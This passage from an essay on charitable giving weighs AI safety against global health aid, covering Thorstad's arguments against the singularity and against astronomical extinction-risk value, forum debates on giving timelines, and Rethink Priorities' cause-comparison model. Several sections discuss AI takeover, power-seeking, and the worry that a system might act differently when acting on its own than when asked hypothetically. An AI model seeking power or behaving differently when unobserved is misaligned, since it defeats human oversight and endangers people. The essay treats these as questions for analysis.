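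### Could the loop still speed up?

A calculation shows how the two claims interact. The record from 1971 to 2014 covers about 21 doublings, so each took about 14 per cent more research than the one before. Suppose AI systems take over all of this research, and each doubling of hardware lets twice as many of them run. The next doubling then needs 14 per cent more work, but twice as many researchers do it, so it takes only 57 per cent as long. If one doubling takes two years, the next takes 14 months and the one after that eight, and if this pattern continues, the curve reaches infinity in under five years.

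Research can therefore become steadily harder without stopping an intelligence explosion. Other assumptions have more effect:

| What happens to each doubling of hardware | Result |
|---|---|
| It doubles the research that AI does | Infinite growth in under five years |
| The same, but a tenth of the original two years can't be shortened | Doublings approach one every ten weeks |
| The same, but half of the original two years can't be shortened | Doublings approach one a year |
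| It adds a fixed amount of research, equal to what AI did at the start | Doublings speed up to about one every eight months, then slow down |

The last row is closest to Thorstad's view that intelligence grows linearly while computing power grows exponentially. On that assumption he is right, and the loop ends after about six doublings. The row with a tenth of the time fixed uses his example of a bottleneck. This bottleneck rules out infinite growth, but computing power would eventually increase a thousandfold every two years, ten times as fast as Moore's law. This wouldn't be a singularity by Chalmers's standard, but few donors would care about the difference.

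The table doesn't account for diminishing returns from adding researchers. Twice as many researchers rarely produce twice as much, because they duplicate each other's work and have to wait for the same experiments. If they produced less than 14 per cent more, each doubling would take longer than the last from the start. The calculation also covers only hardware, while much of the progress in AI comes from better software, where returns to research may be quite different. Thorstad acknowledged in the interview that other researchers, including some at Epoch AI and Open Philanthropy, had built models that contradict his conclusion.

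A donor can test the claim by looking at the time between improvements of equal size. Shorter intervals at constant spending and staff would be strong evidence for a self-sustaining loop. If AI does a growing share of a laboratory's work but the laboratory improves its models no faster than before, AI is replacing human effort without starting the loop. Faster progress isn't enough either if spending and staff are growing just as quickly. This limits the evidence that moved MacAskill by 2025. High scores on tests of machine-learning research suggest that AI could soon supply much of the effort, but the rapid growth in investment comes from people and can't continue indefinitely.

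### Forecasts of different events

Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence, so a forecast of human-level AI does not contradict him. In a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers that he cites, the median respondent gave a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI within 40 years and 90 per cent within 100. Thorstad's working paper *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022) adds that the same researchers' median estimate was only a 10 per cent chance of superintelligence within two years of human-level AI. However, over half put the probability of a weaker version of the intelligence explosion argument above 40 per cent.

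The survey is too old to be a guide to when human-level AI will arrive, but the gap between the answers still matters for premise 5. On the assumptions used earlier, a donor should give now rather than in ten years if she puts the chance of a singularity that makes her savings useless above about 39 per cent. Even if she is certain that human-level AI will arrive well within the decade, her decision depends on what she thinks will follow. She should wait if she puts the chance of a rapid explosion at 10 per cent, but give now if she puts the chance of a milder one that would make her money equally useless at just over 40 per cent.

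Other forecasters use different definitions. Karnofsky's 2016 estimate was for transformative AI, which could arrive without AI improving itself, while in 2025 MacAskill was talking about human-level AI. A donor who compares these dates without checking the definitions may think the forecasters disagree about timing when they are partly predicting different events.

### What this means for donations

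Thorstad writes that belief in a singularity affected philanthropy through the effective altruism movement, and helped shift donations from global health to preventing an AI catastrophe. In the working paper he had called the shift large. He gives no figure in either version, but in the interview he spoke of hundreds of millions of dollars a year, if not billions, that could have saved lives at $5,000 each. He thinks effective altruists in particular need a strong justification for the shift, because they claim to care about what the next dollar achieves. He also worries that research on extinction takes money and attention away from other dangers of AI, such as its military use.

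The podcast's host, Jacob Haimes, checked the amounts and found that Open Philanthropy gave about $136 million to AI safety in 2024 and just over twice as much to global health. The AI safety spending was well short of billions, but at $5,000 per life it would have saved about 27,000 people. Not all of it would have gone to global health otherwise, and the funder, now called Coefficient Giving, has since expanded its work on both causes, so one has not simply displaced the other.

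If Thorstad is right about self-improvement, premise 1 is false, at least for the strong kind of singularity. How much this changes a donor's decision depends on how much better than aid she thought singularity work was. Suppose she put the chance of a singularity at 50 per cent and thought a dollar spent on singularity work did three times as much expected good as a dollar of aid. Suppose also that the work does good only if a singularity happens. If Thorstad persuades her to lower the chance to 10 per cent, the dollar does only 0.6 times as much expected good as aid, and she should fund malaria nets instead. A longtermist who thought singularity work did a million times as much good as aid would still prefer it even if the chance were one in a thousand.

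Thorstad's argument also weakens premises 3 and 5. If powerful AI is far away, present safety research may be useless for the systems people eventually build, just as safety methods for the rule-based programs of the 1980s would do little for modern language models. Later donors will probably know more and be richer, and may have less poverty to deal with. Thorstad concludes that slower progress is a reason to consider leaving the problem to them.

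A donor who doesn't expect a singularity could still fear an AI takeover. Thorstad welcomes arguments for this danger that don't rely on an intelligence explosion, but he thinks their proponents have more to prove. If AI improves slowly, other groups have time to compete with the leading system and people have time to respond. If AI is less than godlike, proponents have to explain how hacking, money and political influence would be enough to destroy humanity or permanently disempower it.

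Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines one of these arguments, that AI systems will seek power because power is useful for almost any goal. He replies that its usefulness isn't enough to show this. Money would help him achieve many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank for it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Anyone arguing that AI is an existential risk has to show that it would want power enough to be willing to permanently defeat humanity to get it.

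To support this, he ran a small test in which he asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The model can therefore recognise an absurd reading of its instructions, which answers one old worry about AI. But the test is weak evidence about what a more capable system would do, because a system may answer a hypothetical question one way and behave differently when it is acting on its own and has something to gain.

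### What one safer century is worth

Thorstad's other argument is about donors who would act even on a small probability. Many of them believe that the risk of extinction is high and that reducing it is astronomically valuable. Toby Ord, for example, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) argues that a higher risk usually doesn't make prevention more important, though it seems natural that it would. He uses a model that Ord and Thomas Adamczewski developed.

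Suppose that every century humanity survives is worth v, that each century carries the same risk r of extinction, and that nothing of value happens after extinction. If r is 20 per cent, the expected value of the future is

0.8v + 0.8²v + 0.8³v + … = 4v.

Suppose a donor cuts this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 per cent, and leaves later risks unchanged. Surviving the century is worth an expected 5v, made up of v for this century and 4v for later ones. The donor raises the chance of survival by two percentage points, so the gain is 0.02 × 5v = 0.1v, or a tenth of one century's value.

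If the risk is only 2 per cent, the future is worth 49v. Cutting the risk by a tenth raises the chance of survival by just 0.2 percentage points, but survival is now worth 50v, so the gain is 0.002 × 50v, which is again 0.1v. In general, surviving this century is worth v ÷ r, and cutting the risk by a fraction f raises the chance of surviving by f × r. The gain is therefore

(f × r) × (v ÷ r) = f × v.

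The level of risk does not affect how much a donor gains by removing a given share of it. A higher risk leaves more to remove, but it shortens the future that the donor protects by the same factor. Even a donor who eliminated this century's risk completely would gain only one century.

If the donor reduces the risk by a fixed number of percentage points instead of a fixed fraction, the gift is worth less when the risk is high. One percentage point is worth 0.01 × v ÷ r, or five years of civilisation at a risk of 20 per cent. Bostrom's 2003 figure for the same percentage point was over 10 million years. The figures differ because Bostrom assumed that humanity has to survive the danger only once and can then expect to last for a billion years, while in Thorstad's model humanity faces the same danger every century.

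The result matters for premise 4. Suppose a century is worth ten billion lives and the risk stays at 20 per cent per century. A $10,000 gift could save two lives through malaria nets. Spent on reducing risk instead, it would do as much good if it cut this century's risk by one in 25 billion. The requirement was one in four billion when only people alive today counted. Including every future generation therefore makes the required reduction about six times smaller, rather than billions of times smaller.

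The model is very simple, and Thorstad tries several changes to it that might still give reducing the risk astronomical value. If a donor could cut the risk by a tenth in every future century, the gain would still be only five-ninths of a century if the risk is 20 per cent. Letting the value of each century grow increases the gain more. Growth can make the future enormously valuable, but mainly for people who think the risk is low. In the journal version, *High risk, low reward*, he considers a civilisation that spreads through space in every direction, so that the value of a century grows with the cube of time. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 60 centuries like the present one if the risk is 20 per cent, and about 75 million if it is 0.2 per cent.

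A singularity might also raise the value of all later centuries at once, which Thorstad doesn't model. If each later century were worth a thousand times as much as the present one, cutting this century's 20 per cent risk by a tenth would gain the value of about 80 present centuries, even if the risk stayed at 20 per cent in every later century. The increase in value would have to come soon, because at that level of risk humanity has only about a one in five billion chance of lasting another 10,000 years. So a donor who expects a very good singularity this century has some reply to Thorstad even if risk stays high, but a gain of 80 centuries is still far below Bostrom's figures.

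### The time of perils

Thorstad thinks the best way to defend astronomical value is to claim that the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils", in which a civilisation has the technology to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control it. If humanity gets through, the risk falls very low and stays there. The next table gives the value of cutting this century's risk from 20 to 18 per cent, measured in centuries like the present one. The entries for a one-century peril and for the lowest later risk apply Thorstad's formula to cases he does not tabulate.

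| Risk per century after the peril | Peril lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (it never falls) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 200 | 160 | 27 | 0.1 |
| One in ten million | 200,000 | 160,000 | 27,000 | 3.7 |

(Thorstad's text gives 160 centuries for a two-century peril with a later risk of 0.1 per cent, but his formula and table both give 16.)

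Making this century safer has astronomical value only if the period of high risk is short and the risk afterwards is tiny. If the period lasts 50 centuries, humanity will almost certainly not survive it, so making one century safer achieves little. Thorstad adds that people usually think risk is high now because new technology gives humanity new ways to destroy itself, and that this reason suggests risk will be higher later. Someone who expects risk to fall by a factor of thousands has to explain why.

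Thorstad examines three explanations. One is Ord's hope that humanity will become wiser, for instance by acting as one instead of as rival nations. Thorstad points out that several countries already contain at least 5 per cent of the world's people, so a united world would have at most about 20 times as much reason as they do to prevent extinction, which is far too little.

In a 2020 economic model, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that richer societies will spend more on safety, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. Thorstad considers this probably the best of the three explanations. But the model treats consumption as the source of the danger, whereas the people who worry most about extinction blame technology. Safety research can also be dangerous. A system for deflecting asteroids, for example, could steer one towards Earth. The result also assumes that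 societies spend the best possible amount on safety, though no country has much incentive to pay for everyone else's protection.

The remaining explanation is space settlement. Colonies would protect humanity from an asteroid or a supervolcano, but Ord estimates the existential risk from all natural causes this century at one in 10,000, compared with one in six from all causes. Thorstad thinks a superintelligent machine able to take over the Earth would probably be able to reach Mars too.

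### Whether AI could end the danger

Donors who expect a singularity have another explanation: AI itself could end the time of perils. Bostrom suggested in *Superintelligence* that it might put civilisation under the control of a single body able to manage every existential risk. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Time of perils* lists related possibilities. AI that shares human aims could block threats from AI that doesn't, and automated police could enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. If AI ended the time of perils within the century, the relevant figure would be at the bottom of the table's first column, where cutting risk by a tenth is worth 200,000 centuries.

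Thorstad does not answer this argument in either version of the paper. He sets it aside in a footnote because he thinks it raises too many questions about AI to settle there. The omission is large because this is the explanation that matters most to donors who want to influence a singularity.

His work on self-improvement supplies part of an answer. A single system is most likely to gain control if it improves much faster than its rivals. If progress is gradual, many countries and companies will have powerful AI at the same time, and each may add to the danger. Lasting safety would still be possible, because several powers could agree to let AI monitor a treaty. A fast takeoff doesn't guarantee lasting safety, because the system in control might be indifferent to human welfare, and it could enforce bad rules for a billion years instead of good ones.

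A donor does not have to be confident that AI will end the danger. If she gives the most favourable case in the table a 1 per cent chance and ignores all the others, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is still worth 2,000 centuries on average. The value falls below one century only if that chance is below one in 200,000, and Thorstad's doubts about fast self-improvement are not nearly strong enough to justify so low a figure. He could object, as Karnofsky did to the Singularity Institute's supporters, that she has no good reason to trust a figure like 1 per cent. The disagreement would then be about how to treat very uncertain probabilities, a question that the model of extinction risk cannot resolve.

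The argument from constant risk therefore undermines only part of premise 2. Extinction would still be permanent, but a singularity that went well would not settle much of the future, because humanity would face the same danger again in the next century. Unless safety lasts or later centuries become much more valuable, a longtermist loses most of the reason to accept premise 4. Thorstad allows that some work on existential risk may be cheap enough that its benefits to people alive today justify it. His two arguments are strongest together, since a donor who doubts that a singularity is coming also loses one of the main reasons to expect the danger to end. But a donor who expects one can accept the whole derivation and still think making it go well is worth thousands of centuries.

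## Donors who choose near-term aid because superintelligence may be near

If Thorstad is right that no singularity is coming, there is a case for moving money from AI safety back to malaria nets. But some donors choose malaria nets because they expect superintelligence soon, doubt that their own gifts could affect it, and want to help poor people while they still can.

### A biologist's reasoning

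ScienceMon (2025) made this argument on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* ScienceMon, a biologist in their thirties who works on cures for chronic lung diseases and has signed the Giving What We Can pledge, thought AI was moving very fast but had neither the technical skills nor the "policy conviction" to do anything about its safety. They argued that if superintelligence came soon and went horribly, they would not be around to help anyone in 2040, and that if it went wonderfully, nobody would need the help very badly. Both possibilities were therefore reasons to give heavily to global health in the next few years.

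The two scenarios support giving early, but they don't favour global health over AI safety, because a gift to safety work would also do more good now than after either outcome. ScienceMon's choice of cause therefore depends on the stated lack of technical skill and of conviction about policy. Lack of technical skill is a weak reason to avoid AI safety, since a donor pays for other people's work and can let a specialist fund choose the recipients. Lack of conviction is a better reason, because a donor who can't tell whether a proposed law would make AI safer or more dangerous can delegate the decision but still has to trust someone else's answer.

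If ScienceMon invested $10,000 at 5 per cent a year until 2040, the money would save just over four lives at today's prices, instead of the two it would save if given in 2025. Giving in 2025 is therefore better if the money has less than a 48 per cent chance of still being useful in 2040. A donor who gives early and turns out to be wrong about superintelligence makes a fairly modest mistake, losing the chance to save about two more lives.

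### Between catastrophe and abundance

CalebMaresca replied to ScienceMon, doubting that the outcomes were so binary. AI could replace almost all human labour, so that people's wealth would depend mostly on what they already owned. Returns to capital would rise while billions of people had no work and no significant savings. A donor who had saved would then have more money to give and more people to help. CalebMaresca added that a future good for humans might still be bad for animals, so a donor who cares about animals could also use the money to help them.

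High returns could make waiting the better choice. MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson suggest in a Forethought podcast conversation, *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, that investments could plausibly grow 10 to 100 times. If ScienceMon's $10,000 grew tenfold, it could save 20 lives at today's prices, and waiting would be better as long as the chance that the money would still be useful exceeded 10 per cent. With a hundredfold return, the chance would have to exceed only 1 per cent. But saving a life might cost more by then, because other donors and governments would hold assets that had grown too, and if they spent them on the same needs, the cheapest ways to save a life would soon be used up.

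Tristan Cook, another commenter, thought capital probably wouldn't be useful. He guessed that AGI would most likely lead to humans losing control or going extinct, and he suspected that most of the good outcomes would look strange. An AI might carry out what humanity would want on reflection, and it is not clear that private fortunes would matter then. He therefore favoured giving more now. CalebMaresca and Cook could agree about when superintelligence will arrive and still give opposite advice, because the decision depends on the chance that money stays useful, multiplied by how much it has grown.

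Contrary to ScienceMon's conclusion, Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* advises donors, as a rule of thumb, to give more now if they think transformative AI is not likely in the next decade, and otherwise to plan on giving more later. The main reasons are that AI may bring large investment returns and new things to fund. Donors worried about AI safety are an exception and should give more now. The page also warns that markets can crash, that governments may seize very large gains, and that a donor's motivation may fade. For a donor committed to global health, then, a short timeline favors saving over giving now unless money is likely to lose its use.

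Jackson Wagner made a different objection. He had once written that it "almost seems like parody" for a funder convinced that AI is about to transform the world to spend everything on quick aid instead of trying to influence the change. When ScienceMon felt scolded, Wagner explained that he had been thinking of very large funders, and that giving to effective global health charities is admirable. But unless AI takes over within hours or weeks, he expected a transition period in which ordinary people could still affect the outcome. Donors would then know more about what to fund than they do now, though many others would be trying to fund it too.

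Wagner also doubted that a donor has to choose between bed nets and technical research on AI. He suggested causes in between, such as faster rules for clinical trials, quick delivery of AI-designed medicines to poor countries, lower international tension and better democratic institutions. Such work could help people now and might also set precedents for how governments share the benefits of AI. Clinical trials are a good suggestion for a biologist, who can better judge a proposal about them than one about machine learning. Wagner admitted that few of these ideas might prove highly effective, and none has evidence like that for bed nets. He was least sure about paying for AI tools that coach people, because companies will probably supply them anyway, just as cheap smartphones did far more than the charity One Laptop per Child.

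He made one exception, for someone who puts the chance of extinction above 99 per cent. He thought such a person could reasonably fund technical research, fund attempts to stop AI development worldwide, or accept death and give to people who need help now.

### How a short horizon changes aid

A donor who expects the world to change completely within a decade should also ask which kinds of aid will help people before then. Malaria nets, cash transfers and programmes that raise later earnings differ greatly in how soon they bring benefits.

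Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works*, a guide to its tool for donors, has an example in which gifts to GiveWell save 11,706 life-years in the first five years, 910 in the next five, 325 in the ten after that and 65 later. The example seems to count all of a child's remaining years in the period when the child is saved, not when the child lives them, since the total of about 13,000 is what $1 million would buy at $5,000 per life if each life saved counted for 65 years. The example therefore puts 90 per cent of the benefit in the first five years, but most of those life-years would never be lived if everyone died in 2036.

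The table shows how much of three benefits remains if the world changes after five, ten or thirty years, with each benefit counted when people receive it. The figures are illustrative and not GiveWell's. In the first case, nets prevent a child's death two years from now, and the child then lives for another 65 years. In the second, a family receives $1,000 in cash, spends $600 in the first year and buys an iron roof with the rest. The roof lasts 15 years and saves the family $80 a year, a return of 20 per cent, which is within the range that studies have found. In the third, a programme such as deworming raises schoolchildren's later earnings by the same amount each year from the tenth year to the fiftieth.

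| Programme and outcome | 5 years | 10 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nets, if everyone dies | 5% | 12% | 43% |
| Nets, if everyone survives | 100% or more | 100% or more | 100% or more |
| Cash, in either case | 56% | 78% | 100% |
| Later earnings, in either case | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Extra income loses its value whether people die or become rich, so the value of cash and later earnings hardly depends on which of ScienceMon's extremes comes true. A donor who is sure of a complete change within ten years has no reason to fund programmes whose only benefit is higher adult earnings.

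The two extremes are very different for nets. If everyone dies in ten years, a child saved by a net gains only eight years, and each extra year of life costs $625 instead of $77. Suppose nets normally do eight times as much good per dollar as cash. If extinction were certain in ten years, they would be only slightly better than cash, and if it were certain in five, they would be worse. The donor in Wagner's exception, who accepts that extinction is coming, should therefore consider giving cash. A donor who values preventing a child's death for its own sake, or because it spares the parents grief, would discount nets less.

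If superintelligence goes well, saving a life now becomes far more valuable. Few people may need ScienceMon's help in 2040, but a child who dies of malaria in 2028 will not live to benefit from superintelligence. In Bostrom's model, a successful launch gives people 1,400 years of life on average, so even a 5 per cent chance of that outcome adds 70 expected years to each life saved, more than the 65 years of an ordinary future. This is a stronger argument for giving to global health soon than ScienceMon's. It also favours saving anyone who would otherwise die before the transition, including old people with few ordinary years left.

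### The break-even for people alive today

How effective would safety work have to be for it to match this aid? If C is the cost of saving a life and N the number of people alive, a dollar of aid saves 1 ÷ C lives, and a dollar that cuts the probability of extinction by d saves d × N lives in expectation. The two are equal when

d = 1 ÷ (C × N) = 1 ÷ (5,000 × 8 × 10⁹) = 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁴.

That is 0.0025 percentage points for a billion dollars. GiveWell's current estimates for its top charities change the result only a little:

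| Alternative use of the money | Cost per life | Cut in extinction risk that $1 billion must achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Vitamin A supplements | $3,500 | 0.0036 percentage points |
| Seasonal malaria medicine | $4,000 | 0.0031 |
| Vaccination incentives | $4,500 | 0.0028 |
| Malaria nets | $5,500 | 0.0023 |

If saving a life costs $5,000, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth up to $400 billion, even to someone who gives no weight to future generations. The case for safety is stronger if we account for GiveWell's limited capacity to use that much money at that price.

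Counting years of life instead of lives slightly favours aid. People alive today have about 40 years left on average and the children whom nets save have about 65, so the requirement at $5,000 per life rises from 0.0025 to 0.0041 percentage points. A high risk of extinction favours safety work. If superintelligence is near and has a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, the children saved by nets have the same chance of dying soon anyway, so the requirement falls by roughly half. Very long lives after a good outcome hardly affect the comparison, because they multiply the value of a life equally whether nets or safety work saved it.

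The smaller a donor thinks the total risk is, the larger the share of it that $1 billion must remove. If the donor puts the risk at 10 per cent, the money must remove one part in 4,000 of it, but at 0.01 per cent it must remove a quarter. Thorstad's doubts about an intelligence explosion therefore matter even to someone who has never thought about the distant future.

### What evidence could show

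Nobody has measured how much safety spending reduces the risk of extinction, but economists have studied what a reduction would be worth. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) models a planner who acts for humanity as a whole and weighs faster growth against the danger that AI takes over and kills everyone. With realistic risk aversion, the planner would pay a great deal to avoid even a small risk, and might prefer not to develop the technology at all if the risk could not be brought to zero. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world invests far too little in AI safety.

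Their model shows how much a solution would be worth, but not whether any organisation can deliver one. Karnofsky raised the same objection to the Singularity Institute's case. A donor could therefore accept the model's conclusion and still be right to buy bed nets.

We will not be able to settle the matter in hindsight either. Suppose that ten years of safety work raised humanity's chance of surviving from 90 per cent to 95 per cent. The work would have saved 400 million lives in expectation, but humanity's survival would be evidence that it had helped with a Bayes factor of only 1.06, far too small to change anyone's mind.

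Donors can observe intermediate steps, such as whether researchers find a technique that works on current systems and whether developers adopt it, and try to estimate the chance of success from those. For example, a $1 billion programme might have a one in ten chance of producing a useful technique, a one in ten chance that developers would adopt it in time, and a one in ten chance that nobody else would have found it. If the technique would cut the risk by five percentage points, the expected cut is 0.005 points, twice what is needed to match aid that saves a life for $5,000. But if the chance of adoption is one in thirty, the expected cut falls to 0.0017 points and aid is better. Both adoption estimates are plausible, and a donor would struggle to rule out either.

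Open Philanthropy's $136 million for AI safety in 2024 would have matched the cost-effectiveness of malaria nets, at $5,000 per life saved, if it cut the risk by about one in 300,000. That seems achievable for a field with so few funders. Someone who knows the people and projects might reasonably believe it, but they would be relying on judgement, not on anything like a trial.

### If the work might do harm

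The calculation so far assumes that safety work either helps or does nothing. It could also do harm, for example if a developer, reassured by a new technique, releases a dangerous system sooner. Commenting on Rethink Priorities (2026), which announced a fund that gives to several causes, Nick Laing wrote that people still hotly debate whether those who have worked on AI risk have done good or harm so far.

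Suppose a $1 billion programme either lowers or raises the risk by s percentage points, and h is the probability that it raises the risk. The expected reduction is then (1 − 2h) × s, which has to be at least 0.0025 percentage points. The next table gives the highest acceptable h. The last column is for a donor who minds causing a death twice as much as failing to prevent one.

| Change in risk, up or down | Highest acceptable chance of harm | If harm counts double |
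|---|---|---|
| 0.003 percentage points | 8.3% | 5.6% |
| 0.01 | 37.5% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 48.8% | 32.5% |

When a programme's possible effect is large, it needs only slightly better than even odds of helping to be worth funding, and the direction of the effect matters much more than its exact size. This makes safety work attractive to a donor who is confident about the direction. But for a donor who has no idea whether a campaign or research agenda helps, the large possible effect also makes a mistake worse. ScienceMon's lack of policy conviction is therefore a valid reason to prefer bed nets, even for a donor who thinks the stakes are enormous. It is a weaker reason to avoid work that is hard to imagine backfiring, if the donor can find any.

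### Rethink Priorities' comparisons

Rethink Priorities has tried for several years to compare such different causes on one scale. Its 2023 report *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization* examined how the ranking of catastrophic risk work, global health and animal welfare changes when donors dislike risk. *Rethink Priorities cross cause cost effectiveness model* introduced a tool from the same year. A reader pointed out that the tool drew 150,000 random samples by default, but it took billions to see existential risk work come out far ahead. Its advantage came from outcomes so rare that 150,000 samples usually missed them.

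In May 2026 Rethink Priorities launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which divides donations among global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks. Webster reports in *Cross-Cause Fund* that the fund distributed more than $700,000 in its first round. Its model simulates the effects of each recipient fund, then scores them under several worldviews that differ on animals, the far future and risk. Rethink Priorities has received grants from some of the organisations whose funds it rates and has done paid research for GiveWell, but says it makes its estimates independently.

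The guide to its donor tool shows what happens when only the attitude to risk changes. In the example, a donor has $10 million, cares only about humans and gives some weight to the far future. A risk-neutral donor goes by the average of all simulated outcomes. An "upside-sceptical" one counts everything up to the 97.5th percentile in full, then counts better outcomes less and less, down to 1 per cent at the 99th percentile and nothing by the 99.9th. The scores were:

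| Fund | Risk-neutral | Upside-sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel Bio (biosecurity) | 1.12 × 10³¹ | −5.18 × 10²⁹ |
| Longview's nuclear fund | 1.11 × 10³¹ | −5.21 × 10²⁹ |
| Longview's AI fund | 1.10 × 10³⁰ | −2.71 × 10³¹ |
| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 |
| Lead Exposure Action Fund | 18,689 | 16,994 |

The risk-neutral donor gives everything to biosecurity, while the sceptic gives everything to GiveWell. GiveWell's score changes little because its simulated results are similar. The catastrophic risk funds have enormous scores because they include the lives of all future generations, and most of that value comes from a few very good outcomes.

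A negative average doesn't show that a fund's most likely outcome is slightly harmful, which is how Rethink Priorities explains the negative scores. Suppose a grant has a 2 per cent chance of doing 100 units of good, a 1 per cent chance of doing 100 units of harm, and otherwise does nothing. Its expected value is +1. The sceptical rule removes nearly all of the good and none of the harm, so the score becomes about −1, even though good is twice as likely as harm and the most likely result is no effect. A donor who distrusts extreme estimates in both directions would treat extreme good and extreme harm alike, and could reach a different answer.

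The AI fund's two scores together imply that the benefits in its best few per cent of outcomes exceed the net harm in all the others by only about 4 per cent. For biosecurity, the benefits are more than 20 times the harm. The AI fund is therefore close to the coin toss in the harm calculation above, and a small increase in the assumed chance of backfiring could make even its risk-neutral score negative. A donor who is unsure which attitude to risk to take, and so uses a weighted average of the two scores, would have to give the risk-neutral score about 96 per cent of the weight for the AI fund's average to be positive. For biosecurity, 5 per cent would be enough.

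A donor who is in doubt about risk can divide the money between views instead of averaging their scores. In another of the guide's examples, a donor puts 80 per cent weight on the sceptical view and 20 per cent on the neutral one. If the donor divides the $10 million by those weights, GiveWell gets $8 million and biosecurity gets $2 million. If the donor averages the scores first, biosecurity gets everything, because even a fifth of 10³¹ is far more than GiveWell's 20,000. The choice between these methods matters as much as the evidence about either fund, and philosophers have not agreed on one.

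A donor faces risk when she knows the odds and ambiguity when she doesn't. Donors who want above all to avoid the worst outcomes have more reason to fund existential risk work, provided it is likely to help, while those who want to be sure of making a difference, or who avoid bets with unknown odds, have more reason to fund nets. In the discussion of the fund's launch, Laura Duffy, who works on the model, said that a very risk-averse donor who puts just 1 per cent weight on effects more than 500 years away might avoid some catastrophic risk funds altogether, because the harm would be so great if those funds raised the risk.

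The current version of the model separates these attitudes more clearly. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* describes one setting for distrust of extreme estimates and another for dislike of having no impact or doing harm. A "cluelessness" factor lets a donor set aside effects in a given period if any guess about whether they are good or bad would be arbitrary, and a "wash-out" factor accounts for effects that fade. The scores above come from March 2026 data and an earlier version of the model, so they illustrate how the ranking changes but are not current estimates.

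The current version also lets users raise or lower each fund's value to reflect how they expect AI to change its work. At launch, the model applied a single 40 per cent discount to every fund outside AI safety, to allow for a catastrophe or for AI making their work pointless. Marcus Davis, who helped choose the model's inputs, said he chose the figure after informally asking several people, some at AI laboratories. Raising the discount to 90 per cent moved little money to AI safety and reduced the total for catastrophic risks, since it also applied to biosecurity and nuclear work. Someone whose worldview is averse to long shots still avoids them when everything else becomes less effective. In this model, then, a willingness to take risks moves much more money into AI safety than a belief that transformative AI is near.

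According to Duffy, the estimates for catastrophic risk funds mostly assume a time of perils, which Thorstad disputes. She considers this a weakness because the risk might instead stay flat or rise and fall repeatedly, in which case numbers like 10³¹ would shrink by many orders of magnitude. Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund* reports less confidence in the split among catastrophic risk funds than in the rest of the allocation, because nobody knows how much of the total danger comes from AI, pandemics or nuclear war.

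Most of this value is irrelevant to someone like ScienceMon, who cares about people who may need help by 2040. Duffy advises users who are sceptical about the far future to give zero weight to effects more than a century away, as five of the model's 14 worldviews did at launch. The scores then depend on the catastrophes that a fund might prevent within a century, and a donor who wants to do more good than malaria nets must again defend the estimate that a billion dollars cuts the risk by a few thousandths of a percentage point.

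## Two donors' schedules for giving before an uncertain date

ScienceMon gave early because poor people may not need help in 2040 or may not be alive then. Jeff Kaufman and Julia Wise, an American couple, also gave earlier because of AI, but mostly to organisations that try to influence AI. Michael Dickens, who has a fixed sum to donate and earns little now, devised a rule for spreading it over the years before a singularity, though neither he nor the other donors know how many years there will be.

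### What Kaufman and Wise gave

Kaufman and Wise had given away about half of their income since 2014. Kaufman (2026) reports in *Donating 80% While It Still Counts* that they gave 81 per cent in 2025. They donated $142,484 out of an adjusted gross income of $176,400, which is the amount on an American tax return after certain deductions. That income excludes $51,564 that the couple paid into retirement accounts before tax, and including it lowers the share to about 62.5 per cent. The donation figure also omits $61,000 of salary that Kaufman gave up at SecureBio, the non-profit where he works, and $29,200 for political candidates.

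In 2021, when Kaufman worked for a large technology company, they donated $400,000, or 51 per cent of their income. He now builds an early warning system for engineered pandemics, and he thinks changing jobs was well worth it because many projects need dedicated people more than money. Giving half of their income in 2025 would have come to $88,200, so only about $54,000 of that year's donations resulted from the decision to give sooner.

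Kaufman, in *Donations*, lists where the money went:

| Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|
| American Security Fund | $50,156 |
| Secure AI Project | $50,156 |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | $10,543 |
| Civic AI Security Program | $10,543 |
| The Alliance for Secure AI Action | $10,543 |
| GiveWell's All Grants Fund | $10,543 |

GiveWell's share was 7 per cent, down from 20 per cent in 2024 and nearly half in 2023. The couple therefore changed what they fund as well as when they give. A donor who accepted only their reasons for giving quickly could have given the whole sum to GiveWell.

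### Why they gave early

Kaufman and Wise believe this is a critical period for keeping very powerful AI from being disastrous. They also doubt their savings will be much use to them. Kaufman sees roughly three futures. If AI goes very badly, long-term savings will be mostly useless and the couple will wish they had done more. If it goes very well, the world will be rich and they won't need the money. Their savings would improve their lives only if AI turned out to matter little, which he considers less and less likely.

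This argument, unlike ScienceMon's, is about what the donor gives up by donating. It is a good reason for Kaufman and Wise to give more over their lifetimes, because charities get money that the couple would otherwise spend in retirement. But it doesn't show that a dollar does more good in 2025 than in 2030, so premise 5 needs other support.

The argument also depends on their having enough to live on if they are wrong. If they used their savings to pay off the house, they would still have about $1 million, and with rent from tenants their income would be around $100,000 a year before tax. They plan to stop paying into their retirement accounts and expect to have given away all their other savings by 2028. A donor without a house or a pension would be taking a much bigger risk.

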